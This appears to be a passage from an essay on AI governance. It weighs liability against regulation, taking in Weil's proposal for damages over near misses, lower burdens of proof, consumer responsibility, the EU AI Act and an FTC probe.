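Dhar does not want to leave these decisions to AI companies. He told Baker that history shows they often don't do the right thing. He had already expressed this distrust in his writing on social media platforms. In 2023 he wrote that the previous generation of technology companies had grown rich on data they often collected by questionable means.

He is less certain about what should replace them. The 2023 article called for a new regulatory body to oversee the kinds of harm it listed. When Baker asked two years later how to stop people from ceding control to machines, Dhar said it was an open question whether existing agencies were enough or governments needed new ones. He also wondered whether humans alone should staff them, or humans and machines together. An agency that used AI to check AI could review far more cases, but it would have the same problem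 of correlated errors as a patient who gets a second opinion from the same model.

### Where liability falls short

Liability has an advantage over regulation when nobody knows which precautions work. A regulator who writes a rule today has to guess what next year's models will do, but a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that liability may be the best tool for shaping AI developers' decisions. Liability works only if companies expect to pay for most of the harm they cause, and in at least three situations they wouldn't.

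A company may cause more harm than it can pay for. In the earlier example, $20 million of testing prevents an average of $40 million in harm. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $300 million, the testing saves it an average of only $12 million, so it has a financial reason not to test. The problem is worst for the "society-destroying outcomes" that Dhar mentioned, because some of them would leave no courts to hear a lawsuit.

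In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil answers that people should be able to sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". The company would pay extra for a near miss because it could never pay for an actual catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and experts expect about a hundred near misses for each one. Adding $5 billion to the damages for every near miss would then make companies face the full risk. This is probably the best reply, but courts would have to accept a very uncertain estimate, and the method does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a near miss first. It also goes further than Dhar's proposal, which covers only harm that someone can demonstrate.

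In other cases, the victims can't prove what caused the harm. If they could prove it only 40% of the time, the testing would save even a rich company just $16 million, less than it costs. Later in 2023, Dhar wrote that modern AI is "relatively inscrutable", which he considered an existential risk, and that a model can give different answers to the same input. A victim may therefore be unable to reproduce the answer that did the damage, let alone explain it.

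One solution is to require less proof from victims. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this because the opacity of AI may protect developers from claims. If easier rules let victims win 60% of the time, the testing would save the company $24 million and be worth doing. But some companies would also pay for harm they hadn't caused. Requiring companies to keep records of what a model did would reduce those mistakes, and it seems a small burden compared with the cost of training the model.

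Gradual harm is the hardest kind to address through liability. If $1 billion of damage is spread across ten million people, each loses $100, and few will sue over that. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers all of them, can solve this when the loss is financial. It does much less for a job applicant whom the same hiring program rejects everywhere, because each employer can say it turned down one person for one job. And nobody can easily put a price on a society's loss of control over its own decisions.

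Dhar's best reply would be to treat this as a question about restrictions. A legislature could require a person to make the final hiring decision because people want that kind of society, and nobody would have to prove damages. But Dhar would then be asking to restrict ordinary businesses in advance, and some would complain that the rule slowed innovation. If he relies mainly on liability, he can't expect it to deal with the danger that worries him most.

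### The consumer's share of the burden

In Dhar's Motley Fool interview, Sharma asked him who could keep society from slipping into a world where AI governs people. Dhar answered that "the burden really is on the consumer", which sounds like a retreat from making companies pay. He said Ezra Klein had made a fair point in a column asking who has the right to tell others what to consume, as had Sam Altman in saying that OpenAI did not want to be the world's moral police. But in the same answer, Dhar also warned of the harm AI could do if people "just let it go unfettered".

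The two positions are compatible if they apply to different harms. An adult who lets a chatbot do all his thinking is mostly responsible for the result, just as Dhar blames himself for relying on digital maps. But a company that releases a dangerous product is responsible for the injuries it causes, and no one could reasonably have expected a 14-year-old to protect himself from Character.AI.

In court, user awareness can still conflict with company liability. Many American states reduce a victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault. If a jury awarded $10 million but found the user 40% to blame for trusting a chatbot, the company would pay $6 million. The more the public accepts that users must look after themselves, the more easily a company's lawyers can argue that a user bears a large share of the fault. Companies also influence how people use their products. A user may know that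 he relies too much on an AI companion and still find it hard to stop, particularly if its maker earns more the longer he talks to it. Dhar could avoid the conflict by stating that companies cannot use his advice about user awareness as a defense.

### The EU and the United States

The European Union relies much more on rules set in advance than Dhar would. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes the EU AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework specifically for AI. Older laws, such as those on product liability, covered AI only incidentally. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the technology Dhar compared to electricity. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

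The Commission can act before anyone is hurt, so it can reach cases that liability misses. But the maximum fine depends on the company's turnover, not the harm. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would pay at most €600 million, even if its model had caused €5 billion of harm. Damages have no such ceiling, which is a reason to have both fines and liability.

The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in this duty and warns that some incidents could go unreported if regulators read it too narrowly. Dhar should want a strong reporting duty, because victims can't sue over incidents they don't know about.

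The US Federal Trade Commission's 2026 probe of AI companies is closer to his approach. It applies an existing law against unfair or deceptive business practices, without a new list of forbidden uses. It also partly answers his question about agencies, because an existing agency has started work without a new AI law. The law is well suited to a company that markets a companion chatbot as safe for teenagers when it isn't, but poorly suited to a machine that keeps running a dead owner's business honestly, because that machine might never deceive a customer.
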